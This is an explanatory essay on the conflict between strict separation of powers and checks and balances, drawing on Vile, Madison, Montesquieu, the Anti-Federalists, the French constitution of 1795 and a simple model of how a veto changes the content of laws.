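# The conflict between strict separation of powers and checks and balances

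## What strict separation and mutual checking each require

The separation of powers is a constitutional principle that assigns three kinds of governmental work to three institutions: a legislature makes general rules, an executive carries them out, and a judiciary decides particular cases under them. English writers first set it out as a coherent theory during the seventeenth-century civil war, Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) made it famous, and the drafters of the United States Constitution built on it in 1787. Checks and balances, a companion principle, let one institution block, review or punish the acts of another, as when a president refuses to sign a bill or a senate rejects a nominee.

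Strict separation forbids one branch from taking part in another's work, while a system of checks requires some of this involvement. A president who refuses to sign a bill, for example, takes part in lawmaking, which is the legislature's work. The two principles are easy to confuse because they usually appear together. The legal scholar Geoffrey Marshall thought it unclear whether checks are part of separation theory or a departure from it, and the constitutional lawyer Kavanagh, in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, includes this doubt among the standing criticisms of separation of powers.

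### The pure doctrine

The usual standard of strictness is the "pure doctrine" that the British political scientist M.J.C. Vile set out in *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory* (1998). He reached it by removing what other theories had added to the idea of separated powers. Earlier writers had used the word "power" in at least five senses: the ability to get one's way, the legal authority to act, a kind of governmental work, an institution, and the people who staff it. Vile therefore avoided the word where he could, using "functions" for the kinds of work and "agencies" or "branches" for the institutions.

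The pure doctrine holds that political liberty requires a government divided into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Each branch has one function and must not perform the functions of the others. Nobody may belong to more than one branch at a time. If a government meets these conditions, Vile wrote, each branch will check the others and no single group will control the machinery of the state.

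A constitution can meet some of these conditions without meeting the rest. The demand for three branches concerns institutions only. Vile expected separate institutions to provide some restraint within government even where they shared functions or members, because bodies with their own procedures, colleagues and traditions tend to develop their own interests. The division into three functions rests on the factual claim that every act of any government is an act of rule-making, execution or judging, whoever performs it. Functions in this sense are more abstract than tasks such as building roads. A single road may involve all three functions, as when a legislature approves the scheme, a ministry awards the contracts and a court hears the case of a farmer whose land lies in the way.

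Kavanagh divides confinement into two ideas: "one branch–one function", which gives each branch a single defining function, and "separation as confinement", which forbids a branch to step outside that function. She rejects both as accounts of any modern state. Courts write rules of procedure and manage their buildings, legislatures punish contempt and breaches of privilege, and executives issue delegated legislation, the detailed rules that a statute authorises them to make. Even when legislating, legislators are also considering the courts, because putting a phrase like "reasonable care" into a statute means deciding how much to leave to judges. These examples count heavily against the pure doctrine as a description. They matter less to the conflict with checks and balances, because a court that sets its own filing deadlines gains no power over a president or a parliament.

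The pure doctrine also requires separate personnel. Without this requirement, two institutions could perform distinct functions with the same people in both, for example if legislators sat as judges in the afternoon. Vile considers separate personnel the doctrine's most dramatic feature and the one that distinguishes its real adherents.

Under strict separation, no branch reviews or blocks another, since that would be interference. Each branch is limited only by not having the others' powers. Legislators who want an opponent in prison, for example, have no prosecutors or judges of their own. Vile called this a "negative" approach to checking, so the restraint itself can be called a "negative check."

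Vile offered the pure doctrine only as a benchmark. Few writers have held it in full, and fewer governments have practised it. He named the Pennsylvania constitution of 1776 and the French constitution of 1791 among the extreme cases, but even Pennsylvania did not fully separate the powers. In *The Federalist 47*, a January 1788 essay defending the proposed federal Constitution, Madison pointed out that the state's president and executive council performed a judicial function by sitting as its court of impeachments.

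### Neighbouring principles

People often defend the separation of powers with arguments that really support something else. To sort them out, the legal philosopher Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, listed five principles that usually travel together:

- Separation of powers: the functions of government stay apart from one another.
- Division of power: no person, group or agency holds too much political power.
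- Checks and balances: one body ordinarily needs the concurrence of another before it can act, which gives the other body a chance to stop it.
- Bicameralism: a law needs the votes of two coordinate assemblies.
- Federalism: some powers belong to the national government and others to the states or provinces.

Division of power concerns how much power anyone has, whatever kind of power it is. A king who splits his realm between two daughters, and lets each make the laws, enforce them and try offenders in her own half, has divided his power without separating any functions. Functions can also be separated without dividing power. In 1690, John Locke set the legislature above the other parts of government but did not allow it to execute the laws or judge cases. Vile named this legislative supremacy as the main objection to counting Locke as a separation theorist. Waldron replies that a supreme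 legislature may conflict with division of power, or with checks and balances, but leaves the functions as separate as before.

Checks and balances also differ from separation in that the kind of power each body holds hardly matters, as long as one can stop another. Two legislative chambers check each other although both make law. An agency that writes rules and also hears cases under them is a problem for anyone who wants those functions separated, but it can still check another body. Waldron therefore classes the presidential veto, the Senate's right of consent and judicial review of legislation as checks and balances. He mildly criticizes Vile for blurring the distinction by writing into the pure doctrine that each branch will be a check on the others, though he grants that Vile had only negative checks in mind. Waldron himself values separate functions as part of the rule of law, whether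 or not they restrain anyone.

### Six prohibitions

Separation itself also divides into parts. "The" separation of powers, argues the Harvard law professor Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), is an umbrella term for six propositions:

1. The legislature may not exercise executive power.
2. The legislature may not exercise judicial power.
3. The executive may not exercise legislative power.
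4. The executive may not exercise judicial power.
5. The courts may not exercise legislative power.
6. The courts may not exercise executive power.

The federal Constitution does not explicitly state any of the six. Sunstein infers them from the clauses that vest legislative powers in Congress, the executive power in the president and the judicial power in the courts, and he defends each on its own grounds. Judges should not legislate, because they lack democratic accountability and because a lawsuit is a poor way to gather the knowledge that a clean-air statute needs. Executive officials should not have the final say on what a statute means, because they would often be ruling on the legality of their own regulations. Sunstein concedes that these are predictions about how institutions behave, and that some may fail in some times and places. The six also do not bind with equal force in practice.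 American agencies decide cases every day under the supervision of courts, but no court may start a prosecution.

Sunstein's list is narrower than Vile's doctrine because it has no rule about personnel. It also leaves out checks, and he writes that the separation of powers, understood this way, "has nothing to do with checks and balances". The Massachusetts constitution that Madison consulted in 1788 contained all six prohibitions in one declaration. The same constitution gave the governor a qualified veto over bills and made the state senate a court of impeachment.

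### Where the checks fall

A grid of three branches against three functions makes the two ideals easier to compare. These entries come from American law and practice:

| | Making general rules | Carrying them out | Judging cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Own function | Senate consents to appointments and treaties | Senate tries impeachments |
| Executive | President vetoes bills | Own function | Agencies decide some cases |
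| Judiciary | Courts review statutes (placing disputed) | Courts review executive acts (placing disputed) | Own function |

Under the pure doctrine, only the diagonal from top left to bottom right would have entries. The other six cells, one for each of Sunstein's prohibitions, would be empty.

The Senate's consent is classed as an executive power because English kings claimed sole authority to make treaties, create offices and fill them. Amar (2024), in *Advise and Consent*, describes the Senate's role as a portion of that executive authority, and the veto as a similar grant of legislative power to the president. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers* likewise treats impeachment as a judicial power held by the legislature. The agencies in the executive row judge cases, but this does not restrain the courts, so a filled cell off the diagonal is not necessarily a check.

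Some of these classifications can be disputed. In 1793, as Waldron notes, Madison asserted that making a treaty is a form of making law. If so, senators who vote on a treaty are performing their own branch's function, and the president is the one performing another branch's.

Judicial review is harder to place, and scholars disagree about it. On one account, it is part of the courts' own function. A court must decide cases according to law, and the constitution is law, so a judge who finds that a statute conflicts with the constitution applies the constitution as the higher law. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), when it said that judges have the duty to say what the law is. If judicial power means authoritative interpretation, as Sunstein allows it may, then legislators who ruled conclusively on the validity of their own statutes would violate the separation.

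On the rival account, a court that strikes down a statute shares in legislation, because it changes which general rules are in force. Kavanagh thinks that where courts have this power, the claim that they only apply the law looks "strained, at best". Whether the court is legislating depends largely on whether one classifies an act by its method or by its effect. The court must find a legal fault in the statute, so its method is judicial even where its effect is legislative. A presidential veto is legislative by either test, since a president may reject a bill merely because it seems unwise.

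### The contradiction

When a president can veto bills, a bill becomes law only if the president assents or Congress overrides the veto, so the president takes part in making law. The pure doctrine reserves lawmaking to the legislature and therefore forbids the veto. The same reasoning applies to any power of one branch to stop another. Such a power gives the branch some part in the other's function, which the pure doctrine forbids. A government therefore cannot follow the pure doctrine fully and also give its branches the means to stop one another.

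Impeachment also violates the pure doctrine, but in a slightly different way. Senators who try a president act as judges, so they exercise a function that belongs to the courts rather than to the president.

The pure doctrine does, however, permit negative checks, in which one branch restrains another by declining to use its own powers. For example, Congress may make something a crime, and prosecutors may decline to charge anyone with it. Sunstein counts this as an important safeguard, because the state can punish a citizen only when both the legislature and the executive agree. The prosecutors have taken no part in legislation, since the statute remains in force and they have only declined to use their powers under it.

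Constitutional lawyers speak of blending when a branch has a part in a function that mainly belongs to another. Most defenders of blending accept that it contradicts the pure doctrine of separation, and they give up that doctrine. Madison held that Montesquieu meant to forbid only the union of two whole powers in the same hands, not "partial agency", a limited share in or control over another branch's acts. Vile reads Montesquieu in much the same way, as laying down a basic division of functions and then adding controls to it. Checks therefore conflict with the strictest form of separation but are compatible with looser forms.

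### What survives blending

A system of checks and balances keeps much of the pure doctrine of separation. It keeps the three branches and the distinction between their functions, without which nobody could describe a veto as a check on lawmaking. Each branch also keeps its main function, provided that the other branches have only a limited share in it. Madison observed that a British king could refuse any law but could not make one by himself. Similarly, the American Senate can reject a nominee but cannot install its own candidate.

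Branches can check each other and still have entirely separate personnel, because a president who vetoes a bill does not become a member of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers* (2016), an overview written for Congress, describes this combination, in which different people must make up the branches but most of the branches' powers overlap. Most modern democracies are parliamentary and do not fully separate personnel. Their legislatures choose the executive, and Vile traces this arrangement to a partial separation of persons, in which some people may belong to two branches but the memberships never wholly coincide. Britain long had judges in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of its legislature. Kavanagh reports that defenders of this practice argued that the judges brought legal expertise to legislation, while unwritten conventions of self-restraint kept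 the two roles apart.

Once a president may veto bills, the branches are no longer all confined to their own functions, and the constitution no longer relies on negative checks alone. A strict separationist can find a breach by looking for any branch that exercises another's function. Under a blended constitution, one must instead ask how large a share of another's function a branch may have, and over which acts. The permitted share can be so large that very little separation remains. Virginia's early constitution forbade anyone to exercise the powers of more than one department at a time, with an exception for county justices who sat in the assembly. But it also let the legislature choose the governor, the governor's council and all the principal executive and judicial officers. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin concluded, in a passage that Waldron quotes, that separation in the early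 state constitutions meant in practice little more than a ban on holding two offices.

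## How strict separation is meant to restrain power, and Madison's objection

Under strict separation no branch can veto another's acts, so defenders of the pure doctrine rely on negative checks, and on voters who can see which branch did what, to keep officials from oppressing the public.

### Restraint without intervention

The case for strict separation starts with the principle that lawmakers should not also apply the law. Locke warned in the *Second Treatise* (1690) that people who both make and execute laws will be tempted to exempt themselves from them and bend them to their private advantage. If somebody else enforces the law, a legislator who votes for a harsh tax will have to pay it. Locke favoured assemblies whose members disperse after legislating and live under their own laws, which he thought gave them a strong reason to legislate for the public good.

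Locke's argument works only if laws are general. A legislature that could fine one named merchant, or excuse one named senator, could favour its friends without controlling the tax collectors. Vile's *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers* (1967) traces the demand for general laws to antiquity. Aristotle held that law can do no more than generalize, and Rome's Twelve Tables forbade laws against an individual. But general laws can still be selective, so Locke's argument rules out only the crudest self-dealing. An assembly of landowners may tax trade and leave land alone, and an honest collector will then apply the exemption for them.

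Separating the functions also makes it hard for one branch to oppress a citizen by itself. Montesquieu feared that a monarch or senate with both legislative and executive power would enact tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. When these powers are separated, legislators who want to ruin an opponent can only pass a law for everybody and hope that others apply it to him, and officials with the same aim have to find a law that he broke. Waldron calls governing in separate stages like this "articulated", in contrast to deciding in a single step to do something to a person.

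These protections last only as long as each branch keeps to its own function. Vile points out that the pure doctrine contains no way to restrain a branch that encroaches on another. If an assembly begins to decide lawsuits, the judges may protest and refuse to help, but they cannot stop it.

A strict separationist can answer that the voters will stop it. When one body alone makes the laws, citizens know whom to blame for a bad one. Some of the fiercest opponents of the 1787 Constitution based their case on this point.

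### The Anti-Federalist case against blending

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the proposed Constitution, thought it mixed powers that separation was supposed to keep apart. *Centinel I*, one of the earliest attacks, appeared in a Philadelphia newspaper on 5 October 1787, signed "Centinel". Contemporaries suspected that George Bryan, a judge of Pennsylvania's supreme court, had written it. Its modern editors attribute it to his son Samuel, who claimed it in several letters when he was looking for a government job.

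*Centinel Number 1* criticized John Adams, the future president. Adams had argued that officials always pursue private interest and ambition, so a constitution should set two bodies with opposed interests against each other and balance them with a third. According to Wootton's *Liberty, Metaphor, and Mechanism*, Adams's 1787 treatise also contains the first known use of the phrase "checks and balances".

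Centinel doubted that anyone could build such a balance. The three bodies would need equal weight, and interests so distinct that no two would combine to destroy the third. Adams had surveyed every constitution on record, and his best example was Britain's, which he said fitted the description in theory. Centinel expected differences in talent and industry to upset any balance almost at once, after which each gain in power would make the next one easier. He also did not see why the quarrels of selfish officials should produce the community's welfare.

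He wanted a government simple enough for voters to hold to account. Most people never follow public business closely, he wrote, and if several bodies share a decision, some citizens will blame the senate and others the house. His model was Pennsylvania's constitution, which gave all legislative power to one assembly and kept the executive and the judiciary separate. Assembly members served short terms with compulsory rotation, and required delays guarded against hasty laws. Under such a constitution, he argued, people with a grievance "cannot mistake the authors" and will vote them out at the next election.

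Much of this argument favours simplicity more than separation. Two legislative chambers can confuse voters about whom to blame even if neither does executive work. Centinel also considered the executive and the courts subordinate to the legislature, so he did not expect them to restrain it. He relied on the voters alone to do that, and he admitted that they would have to be virtuous and fairly equal in property.

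Centinel's other objection was that blended branches would collude. The Senate would share in appointments and treaties as well as legislation. A president would need its goodwill to get anything done or to be re-elected, so he would become either the head of its ruling "junto" or its "minion". He could also use his pardons to protect anyone who committed treason at the Senate's prompting.

The Pennsylvania minority developed this charge. The state's convention ratified the Constitution on 12 December 1787 by 46 votes to 23. Six days later, the *Pennsylvania Packet* printed an address signed by twenty-one of the losing delegates. Samuel Bryan probably wrote that too, so it is not fully independent of Centinel. But newspapers in other states reprinted it, and it became nearly an official statement of Anti-Federalist objections.

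*The Address and Reasons of Dissent* complained of an "undue and dangerous mixture" of powers, mostly in the Senate. Senators would try impeached officers whom they had helped to appoint, so they would be partly judging their own case. Nobody outside the Senate could try a senator who abused this power. The dissenters also argued that a foreign government would need to bribe very few men to get a treaty. Fourteen senators were a quorum and two-thirds of them had to agree, so ten senators and the president could make a treaty that overrode state constitutions.

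The minority wanted a small independent council to replace the Senate in its executive role and advise the president. He would need the consent of a majority of its quorum to act, and the council would record its members' opinions so that each could be held responsible for them. The minority therefore accepted a check on the president, provided that the body whose consent he needed did not also make laws and try impeachments.

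Bernard Manin's chapter *Checks, balances and boundaries* (1994, in a volume edited by Biancamaria Fontana) treats the dispute as one over whether to limit government by boundaries around each branch or by checks between branches. Manin cautions that the Anti-Federalist position is hard to define exactly because the Anti-Federalists were a varied group without common leaders. Both Federalists and Anti-Federalists cited Montesquieu as an authority.

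### What Montesquieu forbade

In essays published between 30 January and 6 February 1788, Madison answered the charge that the Constitution mixed the powers of government. He first defended his narrow reading of Montesquieu, that liberty is destroyed only when the same hands hold the whole of two powers.

Madison based this reading largely on Britain, which Montesquieu had taken as his model of political liberty and where the branches were plainly mixed. The king appointed the judges and made treaties that had, within limits, the force of law. The House of Lords tried impeachments and heard final appeals. Madison inferred that Montesquieu could not have meant to condemn all mixing of powers, because he would then have condemned the constitution he most admired.

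Madison also went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the branches absolutely separate, however firmly some declared the principle. New Hampshire's constitution, the newest, required only as much separation as "the nature of a free government will admit". New York let its governor and senior judges jointly return bills to the legislature. New Jersey's legislature chose a governor who also sat on the highest court and presided over one legislative chamber.

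This is a good reply to anyone who thought the new Constitution broke an accepted rule, but a weaker one to the Pennsylvania minority, who worried about the sum of the Senate's powers, because even a body with nine-tenths of every power would pass Madison's test. The Senate would pass it because it could not legislate without the House of Representatives, appoint anyone the president had not nominated, or try an officer the House had not impeached.

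Madison partly closed this gap in his next essay, where he added that no branch should have an "overruling influence" over how the others did their own work. He and Centinel could only predict whether the Senate would gain such influence. Centinel expected it to dominate the president, while Madison thought the main danger came from the legislature as a whole.

### Parchment barriers

In *The Federalist 48*, Madison argued that some mixture of powers is necessary to keep the branches separate. Unless each branch has some constitutional control over the others, the boundaries between them will fail in practice. Most of the American states had relied on what he called "parchment barriers", marking the boundaries precisely in their constitutions. He thought this had failed because the legislatures kept absorbing the work of the other branches.

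Madison gave several reasons for expecting legislatures to be the ones that encroach on the other branches in a republic. Their members are confident because they believe the people support them. Their powers are broad and hard to define, so they can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure, whereas a president or a judge who exceeds a narrower role is easier to catch. Legislatures also control public money, including much of the pay of everyone in the other branches.

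Madison's first example was Virginia. The state's constitution declared the three departments separate, and Thomas Jefferson, who had been its governor, described the results in *Notes on the State of Virginia*. The legislature had in many instances decided rights that should have been left to the courts, and its direction of the executive while it was in session was becoming "habitual and familiar". Jefferson thought 173 elected legislators could be as despotic as one king.

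Jefferson also explained why nobody resisted the legislature. Executive officers and judges depended on it for their livelihood, and some depended on it to keep their posts. Even a brave official could do little, because the legislature could enact its decision as a statute, which bound the other branches.

The second example, Pennsylvania, was particularly awkward for Centinel because he had held up that state's constitution as a model. The constitution provided for a Council of Censors, an elected body that met periodically to examine whether the legislature and the executive had kept within their powers. The council sat in 1783 and 1784 and found that the assembly had flagrantly violated the constitution in several important ways. The assembly had infringed the right to trial by jury, usurped executive powers, changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and often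 taken over cases that belonged to the courts.

The council also reported that the assembly had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, as the constitution required. Printing bills first was one of the delays on which Centinel's simple government relied. Pennsylvanians elected their assembly every year, so they had regular chances to punish these breaches. Many of them either did not notice or did not mind, and in both cases clear responsibility failed to protect the boundaries.

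Madison acknowledged that executives encroach too. Pennsylvania's executive had often broken the state constitution, but he attributed most of these breaches to the war or to the known wishes of the assembly. He added that it was a large council whose members felt little individual responsibility, so it behaved somewhat like an assembly itself.

The two states are good evidence that declaring powers separate is not enough, but weaker evidence against the pure doctrine. Virginia's legislature chose the governor and the judges and influenced their pay, so the state's executive and courts were weak for reasons that a strict separationist would also condemn. A separationist could reply that secure posts and salaries would have solved the problem without giving any branch a veto. The Pennsylvania minority asked for something similar when they proposed that judges be "completely independent". Madison's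 better argument against this reply is that the limits of legislative power are vague. An assembly can decide a lawsuit and call the decision a statute, and even a well-paid judge with a secure post cannot stop it without the authority to set the statute aside.

### Appeals to the people

If the branches cannot maintain the boundaries between them, the public might. Jefferson had drafted a new constitution for Virginia under which a convention would meet to amend the constitution or correct breaches of it whenever two of the three branches called for one, each by a two-thirds vote.

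In *Federalist No. 49*, Madison agreed that the constitution should keep open a way to appeal to the people, but he opposed using it to settle routine disputes between branches. Constituting America's *Federalist No. 49*, a modern summary of the essay, puts first his objection that Jefferson's plan for such appeals would not help when two branches combine against the third. Madison also thought that frequent appeals would erode the public respect that any government depends on.

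In *The Federalist 49*, Madison worried most that legislators would judge their own conduct. They are numerous and have friends and followers throughout the country, so they would win many of the seats in any convention. The same objection applies to Centinel's scheme, which relies on ordinary elections instead of a convention, because the politicians whom voters are supposed to punish are usually the ones with the most influence over them.

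In *The Federalist 50*, Madison thought reviews at fixed intervals were hardly better. If they came soon after the events, the same passions would still be strong. If they came late, they would not deter anyone, since an assembly set on a project would not stop for fear of censure ten or twenty years later. By then the abuse might have done its damage or become too well established to remove.

The Council of Censors was the only real trial of the idea. Several of its leading members had served in the assembly or the executive during the years under review, and some had promoted or opposed the measures they now judged. The council split into two fixed parties, with the same members opposing each other on every question, even when the questions were unrelated. Madison took this as proof that passion had decided the votes, because people who reason freely about many separate matters will sometimes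 disagree with their usual allies. He had never heard that the council's rulings changed what the legislature did, and he believed that the assembly had once rejected a ruling and won.

Madison thus cited the council's findings against the assembly in one essay and dismissed the council as a partisan body in another. The two uses are compatible only because, by his account, both parties on the council accepted most of the facts about the violations. They disagreed over what the constitution permitted and who was at fault. The division was deep and still visible in December 1787, when two former members, James Edgar and Frederick Muhlenberg, voted on opposite sides at the ratifying convention.

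Madison conceded that a single experiment in unusual circumstances might not be conclusive. But he did not expect calmer circumstances, since a free country will always have parties. He also thought that barring former officials from the council would not help much, because their replacements would belong to the same parties and owe their election to those parties.

### Means and motives

Madison had ruled out both written boundaries and popular review, so in *The Federalist 51* he proposed structuring the government internally so that the branches would keep one another in place.

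Madison began with conditions that a strict separationist could accept. Each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little part as possible in choosing the members of the others and should not depend on them for pay. He made an exception for judges, because their work needs special qualifications and life tenure soon ends any dependence on those who appointed them.

Madison thought independence was not enough. He wrote that the "great security" lay in giving the officials of each branch the "necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers such as the veto. The motives come from tying a person's ambition to the rights of the office, so that a president who lets Congress take over executive work loses power and standing. Officials need both, since they cannot stop an encroachment without legal powers and will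 not use those powers without a reason to.

Madison then applied this to the legislature, the branch he feared most. It should have two chambers, elected in different ways, to make it less likely to act as one, while the weaker executive might need strengthening. He doubted that an absolute veto, seemingly the natural defence, would be safe or sufficient, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested connecting the executive with the weaker chamber of the legislature, which could then support the executive's rights without abandoning its own branch.

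Madison was defending the connection between president and Senate that Centinel had called a junto. Both men expected the president and Senate to cooperate, but Centinel thought they would do so against the public, while Madison thought they would do so against an overreaching House. The structure does not guarantee Madison's version, because the ties that lead a senator to defend a president against the House can also lead him to overlook the president's crimes.

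Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Criticism of Checks and Balances* argues that Centinel's attack on Adams also applies to Madison, although Centinel wrote four months before *The Federalist 51* appeared. Adams balanced social orders, such as the rich and the common people, while Madison balanced offices, but both expected the self-interest of politicians to serve the public. The criticism is fair on that point, but to protect the boundaries between branches, Madison needed only the narrower claim that ambitious officials will defend their own powers, which they can do even while making poor policy. That claim is open to doubt where officials care more about their party than their office.

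### The French constitution of 1795

France soon tried a constitution that gave the executive almost no defence against the legislature. Its drafters had lived through the Terror, when a single assembly and its committees ruled with few limits, and wanted to prevent any such concentration of power. They divided the legislature into a Council of Five Hundred, which proposed laws, and a Council of Ancients, which accepted or rejected them. They gave executive power to a Directory of five men.

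The Directory could not veto a law or dissolve the councils. It could invite the Five Hundred in writing to consider a subject, but could not send them a draft law. The councils had more power over the Directory. They elected the directors, one of whom left office each year, and chose the commissioners who ran the treasury. They could also accuse a director of a crime before a special high court, but could not dismiss him over policy. These powers meant that the separation was not pure, although on the executive's side the arrangement came close to relying on negative checks alone.

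It also contained a clear example of a parchment barrier, an article that forbade the Directory to bring troops within about sixty kilometres of the councils without their permission.

In the spring of 1797 royalists and their allies won most of the council seats up for election. Three of the directors feared that the new majority would bring back the monarchy. On 4 September they filled Paris with soldiers, removed their two dissenting colleagues and arrested leading opponents. The remaining deputies then annulled the elections in about fifty departments. In June 1799 the councils encroached on the executive in turn, forcing three directors out of office. That November General Bonaparte and one of the directors, Emmanuel Sieyès, overthrew the constitution. Their allies among the Ancients used a lawful power to move both councils out of Paris, and soldiers then drove the Five Hundred from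 their hall.

These events fit Vile's general conclusion that separation of powers alone has "uniformly failed" to support an effective and stable government. Historians of the Directory commonly put some of the blame on the powers the government lacked. When it faced a hostile majority, it could neither block the majority's laws nor call an election to replace it, so it had to give way or break the law. But historians also stress the war, the regime's dependence on its generals, the yearly elections and republican leaders' refusal to accept defeat at the polls.

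A veto might have eased the conflict of 1797, since the directors could have held off the laws that alarmed them most. It would not have removed their main fear, because another third of the seats came up for election the next spring and the royalists could expect to gain more. A power to dissolve the councils would have helped even less, because the directors had just lost an election.

The missing powers explain even less about the coup of November 1799. Sieyès disliked the constitution and had joined the Directory hoping to replace it, so he would not have wanted to use a veto in the Directory's defence even if his office had carried one. Madison had argued that officeholders need personal motives as well as constitutional means to resist encroachment, and Sieyès lacked both.

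## Consent before the act: vetoes, appointments and treaties

An American president can veto a bill, which the French Directory could not do, and the Senate can refuse the president's nominees and treaties. In each case, one branch proposes an act, and it takes effect only if another branch agrees. The main exception is that Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The power to enact and the power to prevent

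In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu defined two powers. The "power of resolving", or power to enact, is the right to make a rule on one's own authority or to amend a rule made by others. The "power of rejecting", or power to prevent, is the right to annul what someone else has resolved. Someone with the power to prevent may also give formal approval, but Montesquieu thought this only announced that the person would not use that power.

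He introduced the distinction to deal with a hereditary chamber of nobles. Others could gain a great deal by bribing the nobles over taxes, so the nobles should be able to refuse a tax but not to write one. He then gave the king the same limited power over laws in general. Without the power to refuse laws, the king would soon lose his own powers to the legislature, but letting him enact them would destroy liberty. The king would therefore stay out of legislative debates. He would not even need to propose bills, since he could refuse any he disliked. American presidents have slightly more power than this, because the Constitution also lets them recommend measures to Congress.

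Montesquieu opposed giving the legislature a matching power to stop the executive. He thought that execution has natural limits and usually consists of quick decisions, so a power to halt it would be useless at best. The tribunes of ancient Rome, his model for the power to prevent, could stop executive acts as well as laws, and he thought this had done great harm. He would instead let the legislature examine how ministers had carried out the laws and punish them afterwards.

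By Montesquieu's standard, the American Senate has too much power. He never discussed confirmation votes, but he wrote that the true function of a prince was to appoint judges, and senators who reject a judicial nominee stop a president from doing that. Madison relied on Montesquieu to defend blending powers in general, but the Anti-Federalists who objected to the Senate's role in appointments could have quoted him with better reason.

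### Whether preventing is a share in lawmaking

The pure doctrine forbids the veto because it gives the executive a share in lawmaking, but a defender could answer that stopping a law is different from making one. French jurists disagreed about this in the twentieth century.

In 1920, Raymond Carré de Malberg defended the view that a veto does not make its holder part of the legislature. According to *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004), a French article on the dispute, he contrasted the veto with royal assent. He thought that a king belongs to the lawmaking body if no law can exist without his assent, whereas a veto only lets him resist that body from outside. He developed the contrast while discussing the French constitution of 1791, which let the king refuse a bill twice but allowed a third legislature to enact it without him.

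Charles Eisenmann, another French jurist, replied that Montesquieu had plainly treated the power to prevent as a way of taking part in legislation. He added that assent and veto are the same power, because to approve a law is to decline to prevent it. A king whose assent is necessary can stop any law by withholding it, just as he could with an absolute veto.

Eisenmann was right about Montesquieu, who wrote that the executive ought to have "a share in the legislature by the power of rejecting". But Eisenmann's logical point holds fully only for an absolute veto. If legislators can override a refusal, they can make law without the executive's assent, and Carré de Malberg's distinction has some force. Even then, a president who refuses a bill raises the number of votes it legally needs, which a newspaper or a lobbyist cannot do, though either may do more to shape the law.

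The French legal theorist Michel Troper gives a deeper reason for calling the veto a share in lawmaking. He starts from another of Carré de Malberg's arguments, that the functions of government form a hierarchy. Executing a law means obeying it, so an executive with no other function is subordinate to the legislature and can never restrain it. Troper concludes, following Eisenmann, that Montesquieu's king can restrain the two chambers only because his veto makes him part of the legislative power. If this is right, an executive that keeps to the pure doctrine cannot lawfully restrain a legislature. Reclassifying the veto as an executive act would not reconcile it with the doctrine, because an executive act could not stop a law.

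An executive can share in lawmaking without being part of the legislature. Vile (1998) pointed out in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* that English writers placed the king inside the legislature, alongside the Lords and the Commons. Montesquieu described a legislature of two chambers and an executive outside it that takes part in lawmaking through a veto. The American Constitution is closer to Montesquieu's version, since it gives all the legislative powers it grants to a Congress of the Senate and the House, and gives the president a veto over what Congress passes.

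The account of Maurice Hauriou, a third French jurist, best covers appointments and treaties as well as vetoes. He held that one body can prevent another's acts only if both take part in the same function. In his view, the power to prevent has no fixed legal nature, so it may be legislative in one place and executive in another. On this view, a president who vetoes a bill takes part in legislation, and a senator who votes against a nominee takes part in executive work.

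### What a veto is worth

A simple example shows how the power to prevent differs in value from the power to enact. Suppose a policy, such as the strictness of a pollution rule, can take any value from 0 to 100, and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The existing law is at 30, the majority in the legislature wants 80 and the president wants 50. The legislature makes one proposal, and anyone who finds it exactly as good as the existing law accepts it.

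Without a veto, the legislature enacts 80. With an absolute veto, it has to offer something the president likes at least as much as the existing law, which is at 30. His ideal is 50, so he will accept anything from 30 to 70. The legislature therefore proposes 70, and he signs.

If two thirds of the legislators can override a veto, the result depends on the override pivot, the member whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. Suppose this member's ideal policy is 52 and the existing law is 30. The pivot will support anything up to 74, which is as far from 52 as the existing law is. The legislature can therefore enact 74 whether or not the president agrees, even though a president who could legislate alone would choose 50.

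The results change if the existing law is at 55. The legislature wants to raise it, while the president and the pivot both want to lower it. Any increase would fail under either form of veto, so the law stays at 55.

| Who decides | Existing law at 30 | Existing law at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | 80 | 80 |
| Legislature, with an absolute presidential veto | 70 | 55 |
| Legislature, with a veto that two thirds can override | 74 | 55 |
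| President alone | 50 | 50 |

The absolute veto changes the content of the law, from 80 to 70, which supports Eisenmann's view that the holder of a veto takes part in legislation. But 70 is exactly as far from the president's ideal of 50 as the old law was at 30, so the veto only keeps the new law from leaving him worse off. Only the power to enact would let him set the law at 50.

The president can do better if he can bargain. Suppose he convinces the legislators that he will refuse anything above 60. They would rather have 60 than 30, so they should offer 60. He then shapes the details of the bill much as if he could amend it, and Montesquieu counted amending as part of the power to enact. A line-item veto, which lets a president cancel single provisions of a law, gives him even more control over the details. The Supreme Court struck down a federal version in 1998.

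The value of a veto also depends on the existing law, which stays in force if nobody agrees. If that law were at 10, the president would want a new one badly enough to accept anything up to 90, so the veto would not stop the legislature from getting its 80. The pivot's position matters as well. If the existing law were at 30, a pivot at 55 or higher would support 80, and the legislature could pass it without the president's consent.

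A veto also does not restrain the legislature when the president wants the same thing, because he will sign the bill it would have passed without him. Montesquieu tried to prevent this by giving the nobles and the people separate chambers with separate interests, and by putting a hereditary king in charge of the executive. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* (2026), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the American Constitution does not formally represent social classes. The American veto therefore restrains Congress only when elections produce a president who disagrees with it.

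When the legislature and the president disagree, they may be unable to act. Under the absolute veto in the example, any existing law between 50 and 80 cannot be changed, because the legislature would only raise it and the president would only lower it. The override narrows this range only slightly, to between 52 and 80. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, describes a tendency to conflict and gridlock as one of the system's weaknesses.

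Montesquieu saw the danger, writing that his three powers would naturally come to rest but that the movement of human affairs would force them to move together. Vile thinks this dismisses the problem without answering it. The example supports him, because nobody has to move from 55 if some of the people whose agreement the law requires prefer it to every available alternative.

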